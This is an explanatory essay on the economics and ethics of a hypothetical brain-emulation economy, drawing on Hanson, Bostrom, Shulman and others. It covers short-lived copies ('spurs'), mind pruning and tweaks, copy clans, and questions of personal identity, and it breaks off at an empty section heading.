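# Short-lived copies, partial emulations and pruned minds in an economy of brain emulations

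## What brain emulations are, and four ways an economy could reshape them

A brain emulation, also called an "upload" or "em", is software that reproduces the signal processing of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded even a fly. People have still written about the idea because an employer could copy an emulated worker like a file. The fullest treatment is *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson expects cheap emulations to displace humans from most jobs, perhaps within a century, while staying recognizably human. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom was much less sure that the minds in such an economy would stay human, or even conscious. Much of the disagreement is about what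 an employer could do to an emulated worker and why it would be profitable.

### From a brain to a running program

In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) listed the three technologies needed to make an emulation: fast parallel computers, a way to scan a brain at fine spatial and chemical resolution, and a good enough model of every type of brain cell. A cell model describes how a cell turns incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes in its internal state. Technicians would scan the brain, give each cell the model for its type, connect the models as the scan shows, and run the resulting program. If the cell models are good enough, the program answers questions and does jobs as the original person would have.

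None of this requires anyone to understand how a brain produces a thought. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares emulating a brain to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. So the first people to own an emulation would be able to run a working mind but barely edit it.

An emulation also differs from a program that imitates someone. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model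 would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

Once a mind is a file, its owner can copy it, change its speed and save it. A copy starts with exactly the same memories and habits as the original, and the two diverge from that moment. Speed depends on how much hardware the owner rents. Hanson expects the cost to rise in proportion to speed, up to about a million times human pace. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through a year in under nine hours and would cost a thousand times as much per hour of real time, so an hour of its experience would cost the same at any speed in that range. Hanson also thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes. An accident or a failed experiment on the mind would then destroy only the last few minutes of a life.

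### Why free copying pushes wages down

In his 1994 essay, Hanson explains the economics with the example of a contract lawyer who is already an upload. Suppose she doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, spouse and paintings, so the copy will start with nothing and live on what she earns. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. If the wage is far enough above that minimum, she agrees even if the copy has to take out a loan to buy her own hardware.

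The same reasoning applies to the next copy. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage, and copying stops only when the wage reaches her minimum. Even if most uploaded lawyers find this repellent, the few who accept can supply the entire market, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. The wage ends up near the lowest that any competent uploaded lawyer will accept. A large share of contract lawyers are then copies of that person, and many of the earlier lawyers have lost their jobs even though the profession has grown.

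So far the wage has fallen only to the least that somebody will accept, which might still be comfortable. Selection then pushes it lower. Lawyers who will live on less make more copies, and investors prefer to lend to them because they are the most likely to repay. After enough rounds of copying, most of the population descends from people with unusually modest demands, and the wage approaches subsistence, barely covering the hardware, energy and support that an emulation needs to run. Hanson allowed that the fall would stop early if almost every capable upload refused to make copies at the going rate, but he did not expect people's values to stay the same for long enough.

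Hanson later described the resulting wage to Gizmodo as a sum of costs. For any one type of job,

wage ≈ h + T/n + c

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T the cost of training one emulation for the job, n the number of trained copies, and c whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. Training almost drops out when n is large. If a course of training costs as much as ten years of hardware, and the employer makes a million copies of the graduate, each copy has to earn back about five minutes' worth.

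*The Age of Em* gives a looser estimate. Hanson expects almost all wages to come within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available. Emulations earning that wage would be poor but not hungry or cold, because virtual comforts are cheap. The argument assumes that factories can make hardware quickly and that nobody restricts copying. Hanson concedes that strong global regulation could prevent this outcome, but doubts that governments could manage the necessary surveillance. Wages might also stay higher in some trades that need new ideas, because a large family of copies may be short of them. Contract law is not an obvious example, because a firm that sells a million identical lawyers can build a reputation for exactly what the client will get.

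This argument is ordinary supply and demand, and it is hard to fault given its assumptions. It also explains why anyone would reshape an emulation, because when the wage barely exceeds the hardware bill, a small saving on hardware determines who gets the work. A reader commenting on Hanson's blog post *Alexander on Age of Em* (2016) concluded that no company has a reason to turn down an emulation that does the same work with 10 percent less processing power, and that one slightly improved mind and its copies could take over a whole industry.

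### Four operations on one lawyer

Employers seeking such savings could do four quite different things to the contract lawyer, and people discussing emulation often conflate them.

Employers could shorten an emulation's life. For example, an emulated lawyer could copy herself at the start of the working day. The copy spends an hour checking a lease and hands over her notes, and then her employer ends her or retires her to a speed so slow that she costs almost nothing to run. Hanson calls such a copy a spur and expects spurs to do most of the work in an emulation economy, cutting costs by a factor of two or three. Although her life is short, a spur has a whole mind. She has the lawyer's memories of her childhood and marriage, shares her opinion of the client, and can be bored by a lease if the lawyer can.

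Such lives could greatly outnumber the long ones. In a 2012 talk, Hanson describes a plumber who makes a thousand copies each day, sends each one to a two-hour job, and lets all but one end. The one who continues remembers a leisurely life of two-hour working days, although the copies spent nearly all their hours that day plumbing. People disagree about what it means to end one of these complete copies. Hanson expects emulations to see an ended copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, and in 1994 he compared it to forgetting a party after drinking too much. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, describes switching off a copy as "in a sense killing a person".

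Employers could instead leave out parts of her brain. A lawyer who drafts contracts all day has little use for the ability to sing in tune, and an emulation with fewer brain regions should need less hardware. Unlike a spur, such a partial emulation is not a full copy of anyone. Making one also requires finding out which regions drafting depends on, which is unnecessary for a full copy. Hanson thinks the brain's complex design makes the complete loss of any major human capacity unlikely.

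Another option is to keep all her parts and alter her inclinations. A mind tweak is a small change to a running emulation, comparable to a drug or minor surgery. Hanson suggests that emulations might damp their own sexual desire, perhaps with an on-off switch. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review: Age of Em*, thought this would happen almost at once, since a high enough dose of an existing antidepressant already does it. He also suggested that an employer could apply a stimulant's effect only to the brain centers that matter for concentration, in a worker with no body to suffer the side effects. Alexander took up a character from a song by Zack Davis, an emulation who drafts contracts and whose thoughts drift to philosophy on the job. In Alexander's version, the employer raises the drafter's dose instead of firing the drafter. An employer might even control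 a worker's reward center, which Alexander considered more abject than slavery.

The last operation is merging. Two copies of the lawyer spend a week on separate negotiations, and the firm wants one lawyer who remembers both. If merging were possible, the firm would keep what each copy had learned, and a copy might not have to end in the ordinary sense. One participant in the reading group proposed folding a redundant copy's memories into a similar copy instead of deleting it, but did not know whether this was feasible. Merging looks like the hardest of the four operations because each copy's brain model has changed in its own way during the week, and an engineer would have to know which changes hold the memories and how to combine both sets in one model. Hanson excluded merging from the 2012 scenario, and in the book it appears only in a list of variations.

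Running spurs is the only operation that requires nothing beyond emulation itself, since ending a copy early takes no more understanding than making it. The other operations need progressively more knowledge of how the brain is organized. An employer might remove or suppress faculties that a job does not need, which could be called mind pruning, by leaving out parts, making tweaks, or both. A spur is not in itself a pruned mind, but short lives could make pruning more tempting, because the harm that a harsh stimulant does over months would not matter to an employer whose worker lasts an hour and whose archive copy is untouched.

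### Bostrom's worry and Hanson's expectation

According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom thought that if competition kept driving such changes for long enough, artificial minds might outsource many parts of their thinking and so become less and less distinct as individuals. The lawyer might stop remembering precedents and buy them from whichever program recalls them most cheaply, then do the same with her arithmetic and her judgment of character, until little of the work was hers. Consciousness could also disappear. If conscious minds are not the most effective at earning wages, other minds will earn them, and if those minds replace humanity, Earth could have an advanced civilization with nobody there to benefit, which Bostrom called "a Disneyland with no children". He presented this as a possibility, and it depends on a premise he did not claim to have established, that a mind can do the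 same work as well or better without being conscious.

Hanson expects emulations to lose some inclinations, such as those for art, sex or parenting, but keep the capacities behind them. Alexander had predicted workers "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman", and Hanson replied that this shows too little respect for how human minds function. He argued that the parts of the mind arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so an engineer would do better to repair and repurpose them than discard them. Breaks make people more productive, and a wandering mind helps a worker find hidden problems and opportunities. Hanson could not see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early emulation era, but he offered no assurances about the long term.

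That last qualification brings the two closer than they first appear. Bostrom was writing about the long run, while Hanson writes about an era that may be short. He told an interviewer for MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that it may last only a year or two by the calendar, although an emulation at the typical speed would live through a thousand years or more of it. He also defines the era partly by what it excludes. In the 1994 essay, the ability to merge copies or split off partial minds is one of the things that would end it. In the 2012 talk, he said he was simplifying the analysis by treating each emulation as a black box that an employer either uses or does not. Hanson's forecast therefore partly assumes that emulations stay whole, rather than deriving it. He also does not try to settle whether they would be conscious. He wrote in 1994 that an upload must act as if it feels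 and that many people will believe it does, and in 2012 he set the question aside.

### How much confidence Hanson places in the scenario

In a passage that Alexander quotes from the book, Hanson expects his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and to at least 10 percent without that condition. Neither figure is the probability that the book is right in its details. If the analysis is useful only where the assumptions hold, the two figures suggest that Hanson gave those assumptions about a one-in-three chance, though this estimate is rough because both figures are minimums.

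The assumption most open to challenge is that emulations will arrive while other kinds of artificial intelligence are less than halfway to human abilities. Hanson relied on informal conversations with AI researchers, who judged that their own fields had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance in twenty years. At that rate, human-level AI would be centuries away. Alexander objected that Hanson had overlooked surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected it within fifty years, and did not seem to have asked any neuroscientists when emulation might be ready. AI has advanced far faster than emulation in the decade since, which supports Alexander's view. Hanson also has a bet with Matthew Barnett that emulations will come first. Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 71 forecasters collectively gave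 Hanson a 3 percent chance of winning.

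## The economic case for copies that last an hour

A spur saves money because all she does is work. Hanson expects emulations to be workaholics, but even one who works 12 hours of each subjective day spends the other 12 sleeping, eating and seeing friends, and somebody has to pay for the hardware that runs her during those hours. A spur starts rested, works for perhaps an hour, and ends or retires before she needs any of that. Hanson thinks spurs would deal mostly with one another, and that others in virtual offices wouldn't see them unless they asked to. The drawback is that the worker she was copied from learns nothing from the task.

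### Where the factor of two or three comes from

Short-lived copies save money because an employer doesn't have to pay for their rest. Suppose that hardware costs h for every hour an emulation experiences, whether she is working or asleep. A lasting worker costs 24h a day, which comes to 2h per working hour if she works 12 hours a day and 3h if she works 8. A spur that works for its whole hour costs only h. These figures and the ones below are only illustrations, since nobody knows how long emulations would work or what they would cost.

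Every spur is a copy of a rested original, so the original still has to sleep, but one night's sleep can serve any number of copies. When Hanson's plumber sends a thousand copies to two-hour jobs, they work 2,000 hours in total, and the one who continues spends another 22 hours off duty. The employer pays for 2,022 hours of hardware to get 2,000 hours of plumbing, or about 1.01h per hour of work. Alexander's *Book Review* takes this further with a surgeon who gets one proper night's sleep. Each time a copy tires, she finishes her current operation and ends, and the hospital starts another copy of the surgeon as she was that morning. Alexander also considers running a worker's vacation at a thousand times her working speed so that she returns to work sooner. That would save her employer time but wouldn't reduce the hardware bill, since an hour of experience costs the same at either speed.

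The employer has to weigh this saving against what the task would have taught. Let a lasting worker cost k times h per working hour, and let L be the value of what she would learn in that hour. The spur is cheaper when

h + L < kh, that is, when L < (k − 1)h.

If the lasting worker has a 12-hour day, a spur is worth using whenever an hour's learning is worth less than one hour of hardware. With an 8-hour day, the threshold is two hours. Any time she spends reading her spurs' notes reduces the saving. For a 12-hour worker, six minutes of reading costs as much as 0.2 hours of hardware, a fifth of the saving.

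Most single hours of work teach little, but small lessons add up if a worker can use them for long enough. Suppose the contract lawyer has 20,000 working hours left and competition from spurs keeps the value of each one near h. An hour of practice that makes her permanently 0.005 percent more productive is then worth about h, because 20,000 × 0.00005 = 1. At that rate, 2,000 hours of practice, about a year of full-time work today, would make her 10 percent more productive. So a spur is a better choice than a lawyer with a 12-hour day where a year's experience adds less than about 10 percent to productivity, while the lasting lawyer is better where people improve faster.

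Even in those trades, not every copy needs to last. If forty copies of the lawyer check forty similar leases, they probably learn much the same things, and the firm needs only one of them to remember. Hanson thinks copies who adapted to different tasks may be hard to merge, so whatever the other thirty-nine noticed survives only in their notes. The firm would do best to keep one copy, perhaps the one who learned most, and end the rest. This may be why spurs could do most of the work even in an economy of highly skilled people.

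Spurs might also help the original stay employable. Hanson expects minds to grow less flexible with experience, so that after a subjective century or more an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones. The hours a spur lives do not age the original. A lawyer who hands routine leases to spurs could spend her limited career on cases that teach her something.

### Why an hour

Hanson bases his preference for hour-long tasks on figures for human fatigue, which Alexander quotes from the book. Mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 percent for each minute of rest. Someone who starts fresh and works for 60 minutes drops to 94 percent of her best performance, averages 97 percent, and needs 6 minutes to recover. Counting the break, she averages 88 percent over the 66 minutes. A spur who works the same 60 minutes and then ends never takes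 the break, so she averages 97 percent and produces 10 percent more per minute.

Ten-minute spurs would be fresher still, averaging 99.5 percent, but they would lose their advantage over hour-long spurs if starting each one and collecting her results took more than about twenty seconds. A copy who worked without a break and tired at a steady 0.1 percent a minute would reach zero after 16 hours and 40 minutes. Fatigue is unlikely to stay linear for that long, but the estimate suggests that copies who work for 24 hours and then end, as in another of Alexander's examples, would need breaks. Skipping breaks matters much less than skipping sleep and leisure, though.

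### Retirement instead of an ending

An employer who doesn't want to end a spur can retire her at a very low speed. That costs little per hour of real time, but retirement is meant to last a long time, and a spur earns very little in an hour of work to pay for it.

Suppose that investments double every month along with the economy, as Hanson expects, and that a firm funds each spur's retirement by setting aside h, the cost of running her for one subjective hour. This doubles her cost and eliminates the saving over an emulation who works 12 hours a day. The fund earns a little under 0.1 percent an hour, enough to run her at just under a thousandth of human speed, or about a millionth of the speed at which Hanson expects a typical emulation to work. If the emulation era lasts two calendar years, she experiences about 17 hours of retirement.

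The firm could give her more time by storing her and waiting. After a year, the same fund would have doubled twelve times and could buy more than 4,000 hours at constant hardware prices. Even a hundredth of h would buy her about 41 hours. But she would then depend on the firm and its successors to keep their promise through a period of extremely fast change, and Hanson thinks such instability limits how long even slow retirees can expect to live.

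### Copies that keep secrets

Ending a copy also destroys whatever she has learned, which is useful in jobs that involve other people's secrets. Hanson suggests spurs for counseling, auditing and law enforcement. A police spur could read someone's private files and report only the crimes she found.

A more elaborate use of short-lived copies is a sealed "safe" that lets out a single yes or no. In a talk about the book, Hanson gives the example of a president who wants to invade a country but can't reveal why. The president and a skeptical citizen each put a copy of themselves into the safe, where the president's copy explains everything. The citizen's copy then reports whether the reasons are good. The citizen outside never hears the secret, but gets the judgment of somebody who was the same person a short while ago.

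Some information can still leak. *Bits Of Secrets*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of someone who wants to keep an associate away from a party because the associate's ex will be there. Offering to use the box and being willing to pay for it are already clues. The length of the conversation and the traces the copies leave when they look things up could also carry a message. Hanson would therefore run every box for a standard time, hide which sources the copies consult, and let out only one bit.

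The persuader's copy might also threaten the listener, so an independent judge would sit in and return "void" if it suspected a threat. A box with three possible answers can carry at most about 1.6 bits. To save money, traders could bet on what answer a box would produce if it were run, and only a small share of boxes would ever be run.

The scheme fails if somebody secretly keeps a copy of the listener. Two recent papers address the same problem for AI agents. *NDAI* (2025) considers an inventor who must reveal an idea to sell it and cannot make the buyer forget it. In its model, AI agents for both sides inspect the invention and bargain inside a secure cryptographic box. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that software agents could keep hidden copies unless technology prevents it, and relies on sealed hardware that can prove to outsiders which procedure it is following. A seller could then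 show an innovation knowing that the information will disappear if there is no deal. An emulation entering a safe would want the same proof, because a hidden copy of her would be held captive, in addition to leaking the information.

### Shulman's superorganisms

In Hanson's account, spurs are mainly a way for ordinary emulations to get more done. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that the gains from ending copies freely are large enough to determine who survives in the market. His superorganisms are groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Because the members don't object to being ended, the group can do several things that self-concerned emulations would resist.

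The simplest method is to copy a worker at her best. An employer saves her state regularly, works out when she was most productive, and starts a copy from that state for each short task. When the task is done, the employer ends the copy and runs a fresh one on the same hardware. If a job is too long for this, a copy first learns the background, and the employer saves that copy's state and starts new copies from it for the remaining pieces. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, which is plausible given the sums above. If a worker's best hour is 20 percent more productive than her average rested hour, copies that also skip sleep, leisure and breaks do about 2.6 times as much work on the same hardware as a worker with a 12-hour day, and about 4 times as much as one with an 8-hour day.

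Unlike those one-time gains, gains from training accumulate. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, keep the best as the starting point for the next round, and end the others. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of a thousand copies will on average score 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9, though some of that lead would be luck on the test. Hanson likewise expects employers to want a lot of variation among trainees but little among workers. The failed trainees need not add much to the cost of each worker. If a thousand copies each take a ten-year course and the best one then makes a billion hour-long spurs, each spur's share of the training is about five minutes of hardware time.

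Shulman expected the same kind of trial on the emulation software, with changes that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or different genes. Most of the altered copies would probably be impaired or mentally ill. Shulman thought experimenters must be able to end these copies and reuse their hardware, so a population that accepts spurs could also find out much more easily which alterations are profitable.

Short lives could also keep workers loyal. An employer can put copies of a saved emulation through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software, until the emulation's motives are clear. Every new copy starts with those motives, and a copy who ends after a short shift has little time for them to change. Shulman thought a superorganism could staff armies, bureaucracies or teams of treaty inspectors this way, and use them to uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

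All this matters more when wages are near subsistence. Suppose superorganisms, which pay h in hardware costs for each hour of work, keep adding copies until the hourly wage falls to h. A self-concerned emulation with a 12-hour day pays 2h for each hour she works, so her wages cover only half her hardware costs. Unless her experience makes her twice as productive, she has to live on savings or give up the hardware. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could easily become most of the population in an unregulated market. A country could ban them, but if economies double in weeks, a country that allowed them might soon be powerful enough to impose its own rules.

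### Contracts instead of loyalty

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, another post on Overcoming Bias. He did not dispute that short-lived copies are productive, but doubted that they need to be devoted to a group or that such groups would grow very large.

Hanson argued that property rights, contracts and trade can provide most of Shulman's gains at low cost. Farmers have long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their land, and those who used resources more efficiently often displaced the others. An emulation can also agree, before a copy is made, that the copy will start with certain resources and that her life will end when she can no longer pay for it. Such deals would favor emulations who accept them peacefully, but that takes less selection than devotion to a superorganism would. Emulations need property rights anyway to keep copies of other people from robbing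 or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a clan would cost little more.

Hanson also thought that restarting everyone from one saved mind would slow innovation. Copies who stay in different jobs adapt to them. A group that keeps only one version has to pick the one that does best on average, which may be much worse at each job than the specialist it replaces.

Shulman assumes that sharing values is easy, which Hanson also questioned. A mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it, and if parts of a large organization adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart in ways that are hard to detect. Species and firms achieve strong loyalty in small units but much less in large ones. Hanson accepted that workers copied from the same trained emulation could coordinate somewhat more easily, but saw no reason for this advantage to extend much further. A reader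 commented that shared values are not enough anyway, because a clan whose members all put the individual first would agree perfectly but gain little from it.

Hanson's reply is convincing about the size of groups but much less so about what happens to individual workers. A copy ends after an hour, whether out of loyalty or because she can no longer pay for her hardware, and emulations who refuse such terms lose the work. Reason's review *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* doubted that spurs would go along with this and saw a potentially huge source of conflict, but it also noted that copies with only enough energy and computing time for their task would have little chance to rebel. The contract is therefore easy to enforce, but that doesn't show that the copy still agrees to it. Agreement is even less certain for Shulman's experiments, because an emulation who accepts ending after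 an hour of drafting might not agree to be one of a thousand failed alterations.

### Forgetting an hour or dying

Whether spurs would accept such terms depends partly on what they think is happening to them. In the talk, Hanson returns to the comparison with a party that a guest knows they will forget. Near the end, the guest could panic at being about to die, or could think of tomorrow's person as themselves. Hanson predicts that emulations will take the calmer view, "not because it's philosophically correct", but because a competitive world selects for people who hold it. Alexander similarly argues that only some emulations need to think this way, since they are the ones who will volunteer. These arguments give good reason to expect calm spurs, but they aren't evidence that the spurs would be right, because selection would produce the same calm if they were mistaken.

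In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes an experience similar to a spur's. He had taken sleeping pills that leave a person awake for an hour, then erase all memory of the second half of that hour. During that half-hour, he remembered the past as usual but knew he would not remember the present later. If he solved a practical problem, he had to write himself a letter about it, as if to someone else, and he once found such a letter under his razor. A spur who leaves notes for the original is in much the same position, except that the original has been awake the whole time, doing other things.

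Parfit thought that what matters in survival is a psychological relation, which he called relation R, rather than being the same person. Relation R can consist of direct connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, or of overlapping chains of strong connections, as long as they have the right cause. Moore and Gottlieb write in *Never forget where you came from* that, on this view, there could be future copies of a person who are not that person, but whom the person has just as much reason to care about as a future self.

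That should reassure the lawyer before the copying more than the spur afterwards. Beforehand, the lawyer has relation R to everyone who will wake up, including the one whose life continues. By the end of the hour, the spur still has relation R to her own past, and the lawyer who lives on resembles her only because they share that past. But nobody will remember the spur's hour or carry out the intentions she formed in it.

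Shulman cited the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, which asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveler's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the target faculty accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveler survives, and slightly fewer that the traveler dies. Shulman noted that the question covers only a person's later copies, not two copies of the same ancestor. The traveler also keeps every memory, while a spur's last hour is lost, so a philosopher could consistently accept the teletransporter and refuse to be a spur.

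A spur might cooperate without settling any of this. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would give her life for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who cares only about the overall outcome might accept being ended whenever a replacement would do more good.

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, readers tried to work out when forgetting becomes death. One asked whether erasing the last minute of someone's memories would be killing, and whether it would matter if the erasure restored their mind exactly as it was a minute ago. That has the same result as ending the person and starting a backup. Running a spur differs only in that the backup is already awake when the other copy ends. Another reader replied that this difference is what matters, because two people are then having different experiences and one of them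 stops. This seems to me the crux, and the comparison with a forgotten party doesn't settle it, since only one person was at the party.

Another objection was that a spur's hour differs from an ordinary forgotten hour because she spends it knowing that the original intends to destroy whatever is unique to her. She may come to see the original as an enemy, and ending her would then risk killing someone without consent. One reply was that the original could take about ten seconds to ask her.

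Holden Karnofsky, in *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, imagines how that conversation might go. Someone orders a temporary copy to help with a report, only half listens to the explanation, and wakes up in a virtual hotel room as the copy. The original tells the copy that ending will be like any night's sleep, except that it will lose one day's memories and wake up as the original. The copy suspects that it will die. If it refuses to end, the original can offer it slow retirement, or a life at normal speed as a kind of identical twin, in which case neither of them may make temporary copies again.

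The copy in the sketch admits that it pictured itself as the permanent one. If someone makes a thousand copies and keeps one, that expectation is wrong for 999 of them. Karnofsky thinks most people would go through the conversation in their heads before agreeing, and he is relaxed about being replaced himself. In *What counts as death*, on the blog Cold Takes, he writes that being vaporized and copied elsewhere would just be teleporting. But the alternatives in the sketch cost money, and an employer paying subsistence wages would prefer to copy people who never ask for those alternatives.

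### What a spur loses

A spur has a whole mind while she runs, and if emulations are conscious, so is she. She loses everything that would have come after the hour. She will not remember it or get better at her job, and others will have to carry out any plans she makes. She may also lose her friends, since people are hurt when someone forgets what they said. To avoid this, Hanson proposes copying whole teams, who work together and then end or retire together.

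How bad this is depends on how much an hour is worth to someone who will forget it. *For what X would you be indifferent between living X days*, a question on an internet forum, asks how many days, each forgotten when it ends, would be worth ten ordinary days. Someone who answers 12 values a forgotten day almost as much as a remembered one, and should care a great deal about how spurs spend their hours. Someone who answers 1,000 values a forgotten day only a hundredth as much, and should presumably care equally little about most of their own dreams, since they forget those too.

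The surviving copies' memories would be poor evidence of how much emulations work. When an audience member asked how emulations could have both long hours and plenty of leisure, Hanson answered that the plumber who recalls two-hour working days is misremembering. He added that emulations would know this if anyone asked, and would be fooling themselves much as people do about going to work. He also thinks they would probably like the work. In Shulman's version, every shift can begin with the same memory of leisure, because each copy starts from the same state, saved one morning, and no new memories carry over until the employer saves a later state.

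## Could parts of an emulated mind be cut out, and would it pay?

A spur runs a whole human brain even if her only task is to check a lease. If an employer could leave out the parts that task doesn't require, each hour of her work would need less hardware, adding to the saving from short lives. Whether the employer gains depends on how much the missing parts contributed to the work.

### When a cut pays

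Suppose an employer removes a fraction f of the hardware that an emulated worker needs, and her output falls by a fraction g. Each unit of hardware then yields

(1 − g) / (1 − f)

times as much work as before, which is an improvement whenever g is less than f. If the contract lawyer runs on 10 percent less hardware and drafts 5 percent fewer contracts, the result is 0.95/0.90, and the employer gets about 5.6 percent more work for the same money. If she runs on 30 percent less hardware and drafts 40 percent fewer contracts, the result is 0.60/0.70, and the employer loses about 14 percent.

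These sums treat hardware as the only cost, which is nearly true at subsistence wages. If hardware is only a share s of what the employer pays, a cut is worthwhile only if g < sf. At the top of Hanson's range for wages, s would be about a quarter. The 10 percent cut would then save only 2.5 percent of the lawyer's cost while losing 5 percent of her output, so the employer would do better not to make it. Pruning becomes more attractive as competition pushes wages down.

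Altering an emulated mind can pay either by saving hardware or by making the worker more productive. An employer might remove a large brain region because it is expensive to run, or suppress a feeling that distracts the worker, even if that feeling costs almost nothing to run.

Finding a good cut might be expensive, but somebody only has to do it once. The reader of *Alexander on Age of Em* who imagined a 10 percent saving in processing power also worked out how the search could pay for itself. If the researchers who found the saving licensed it for 5 percent of the altered workers' wages, employers would still save about 5 percent, and the researchers would collect 5 percent of an entire industry's wages until somebody found a better method. That would be a strong incentive to search, provided that rivals couldn't inspect an altered worker and copy the change without paying.

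### How much of a brain might be spare

In his blog post *General Evolvable Brains*, Hanson guessed that for many job tasks an employer could remove 50 to 90 percent of an emulation's brain modules before performance suffered too much. If hardware costs fell in proportion and output stayed the same, workers would become two to ten times cheaper. Spurs, by comparison, cut costs by a factor of two or three.

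Hanson starts with single-celled organisms, which make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. Making the extra enzymes uses resources, but it gives evolution more ways to reach a useful new combination. He compares this to a toy problem in which random changes to a circuit must produce a particular mapping from four inputs to four outputs. Four logic gates are enough for any such mapping, but random search works well only with more, such as sixteen. He thinks human brains may be general for the same reason, with an extra-large set of mental tools that can combine in many ways to do the same task. This would explain why people use smaller volumes of their brains as they get better at something, and why a damaged brain can often achieve the same result in another way.

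An employer who has already found a circuit that drafts contracts does not need the spare gates. This conflicts with Hanson's view in *The Age of Em* that emulations are unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely, unless most of the surplus is duplication. Suppose six modules can each help the lawyer recall a precedent. Removing three saves hardware, and she can still recall precedents, although she may find it harder to learn a different job. The post, however, describes discarding modules that the task does not need, and some of those could be the only ones that let her enjoy a joke. A large saving could therefore leave her with all her main capacities or with very few.

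*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of chip common in AI data centers, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Most of this cost comes from simulating synapses, the connections between neurons. Synapses account for 98 percent of the computation in a straightforward simulation. In a more efficient one, the number of chips depends on the memory needed to store the synapses.

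Since many synapses are weak, deleting the weakest 50 to 90 percent might shrink the memory needed by a factor of two to ten. The $80,000 figure is for no such pruning, the central estimate of $40,000 is for a moderate amount, and the $20,000 figure is for an aggressive amount. Halving the bill would pay as long as output fell by less than half, and quartering it would pay as long as output fell by less than three quarters. These margins are generous, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work after such a cut. Pruning would also thin out the whole brain instead of removing a chosen faculty, so the worker might keep all her abilities but be somewhat worse at each.

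Leaving long-term learning out of a spur who will last only an hour would roughly halve the memory each synapse needs, from 32 bytes to 16 before any compression, but her employer would lose nearly all the work. She has to remember the first page of the lease when she reaches the last one, and according to the same post, an emulation with fixed synapses would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

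### Why Hanson expects most faculties to survive

Hanson starts from the premise that engineers who have ported a brain without understanding it have little idea what would happen if some of its cells were missing. In his 1994 essay, he noted that evolution has mostly left old, complex brain systems alone and added new functions by wrapping modules around them. He expected people with a limited understanding of the brain to do much the same, giving it better tools while leaving the inside as it was. In *The Age of Em*, he allows for a thousand useful mind tweaks but assumes that nobody can usefully reorganize an emulation beyond that.

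He then argues that the size of a brain part is a poor guide to what an emulation would lose without it. *How Good 99% Brains?* distinguishes two ways to measure part of a software system: by its lines of code, which roughly indicate how much understanding went into it, or by the processing and memory it uses. Hanson thinks that brain volume corresponds to resource use, because activity levels are roughly similar throughout the brain. A large region could therefore be fairly simple, and a small one could hold an enormous amount of detail. Saving 1 percent of a program's resources by deleting the code that uses the least would remove so much code that the program would probably lose many of its abilities. Deleting the most self-contained 1 percent of the code would do far less damage.

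Hanson drew this distinction to explain why he expected emulations to arrive before human-level AI, but it also indicates which parts a cost-cutting employer would try to remove. Removing an intricate part that uses 0.1 percent of the hardware saves money only if output falls by less than 0.1 percent, so an employer who just wants a smaller hardware bill would probably leave such parts alone. The savings are in large, simple regions, which engineers are also likely to understand first. This fits Hanson's predictions that emulations may expand or shrink particular brain regions, and that they will lose inclinations more readily than capacities.

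Hanson expects the most entrenched features of human minds to last longest, namely those that support social interaction, embody shared standards, or are common to most mammals. If an employer altered how the lawyer takes turns in conversation, her colleagues would still expect the usual way. Shared standards such as languages are similarly hard to abandon, because one worker gains nothing by changing alone. Features common to mammals are so old that many other parts of the brain probably depend on them. In his reply to Alexander, Hanson also pointed out that workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to those who manage relationships and office politics, and that love and sex can help people form those relationships.

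This social protection is strongest for the minority of emulations who last. A lawyer with a long career needs colleagues who trust her, but a spur who checks one lease alone and ends an hour later has no office politics to manage. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work. Teams that employers copy and end together could also change their standards together.

### Brains and old software

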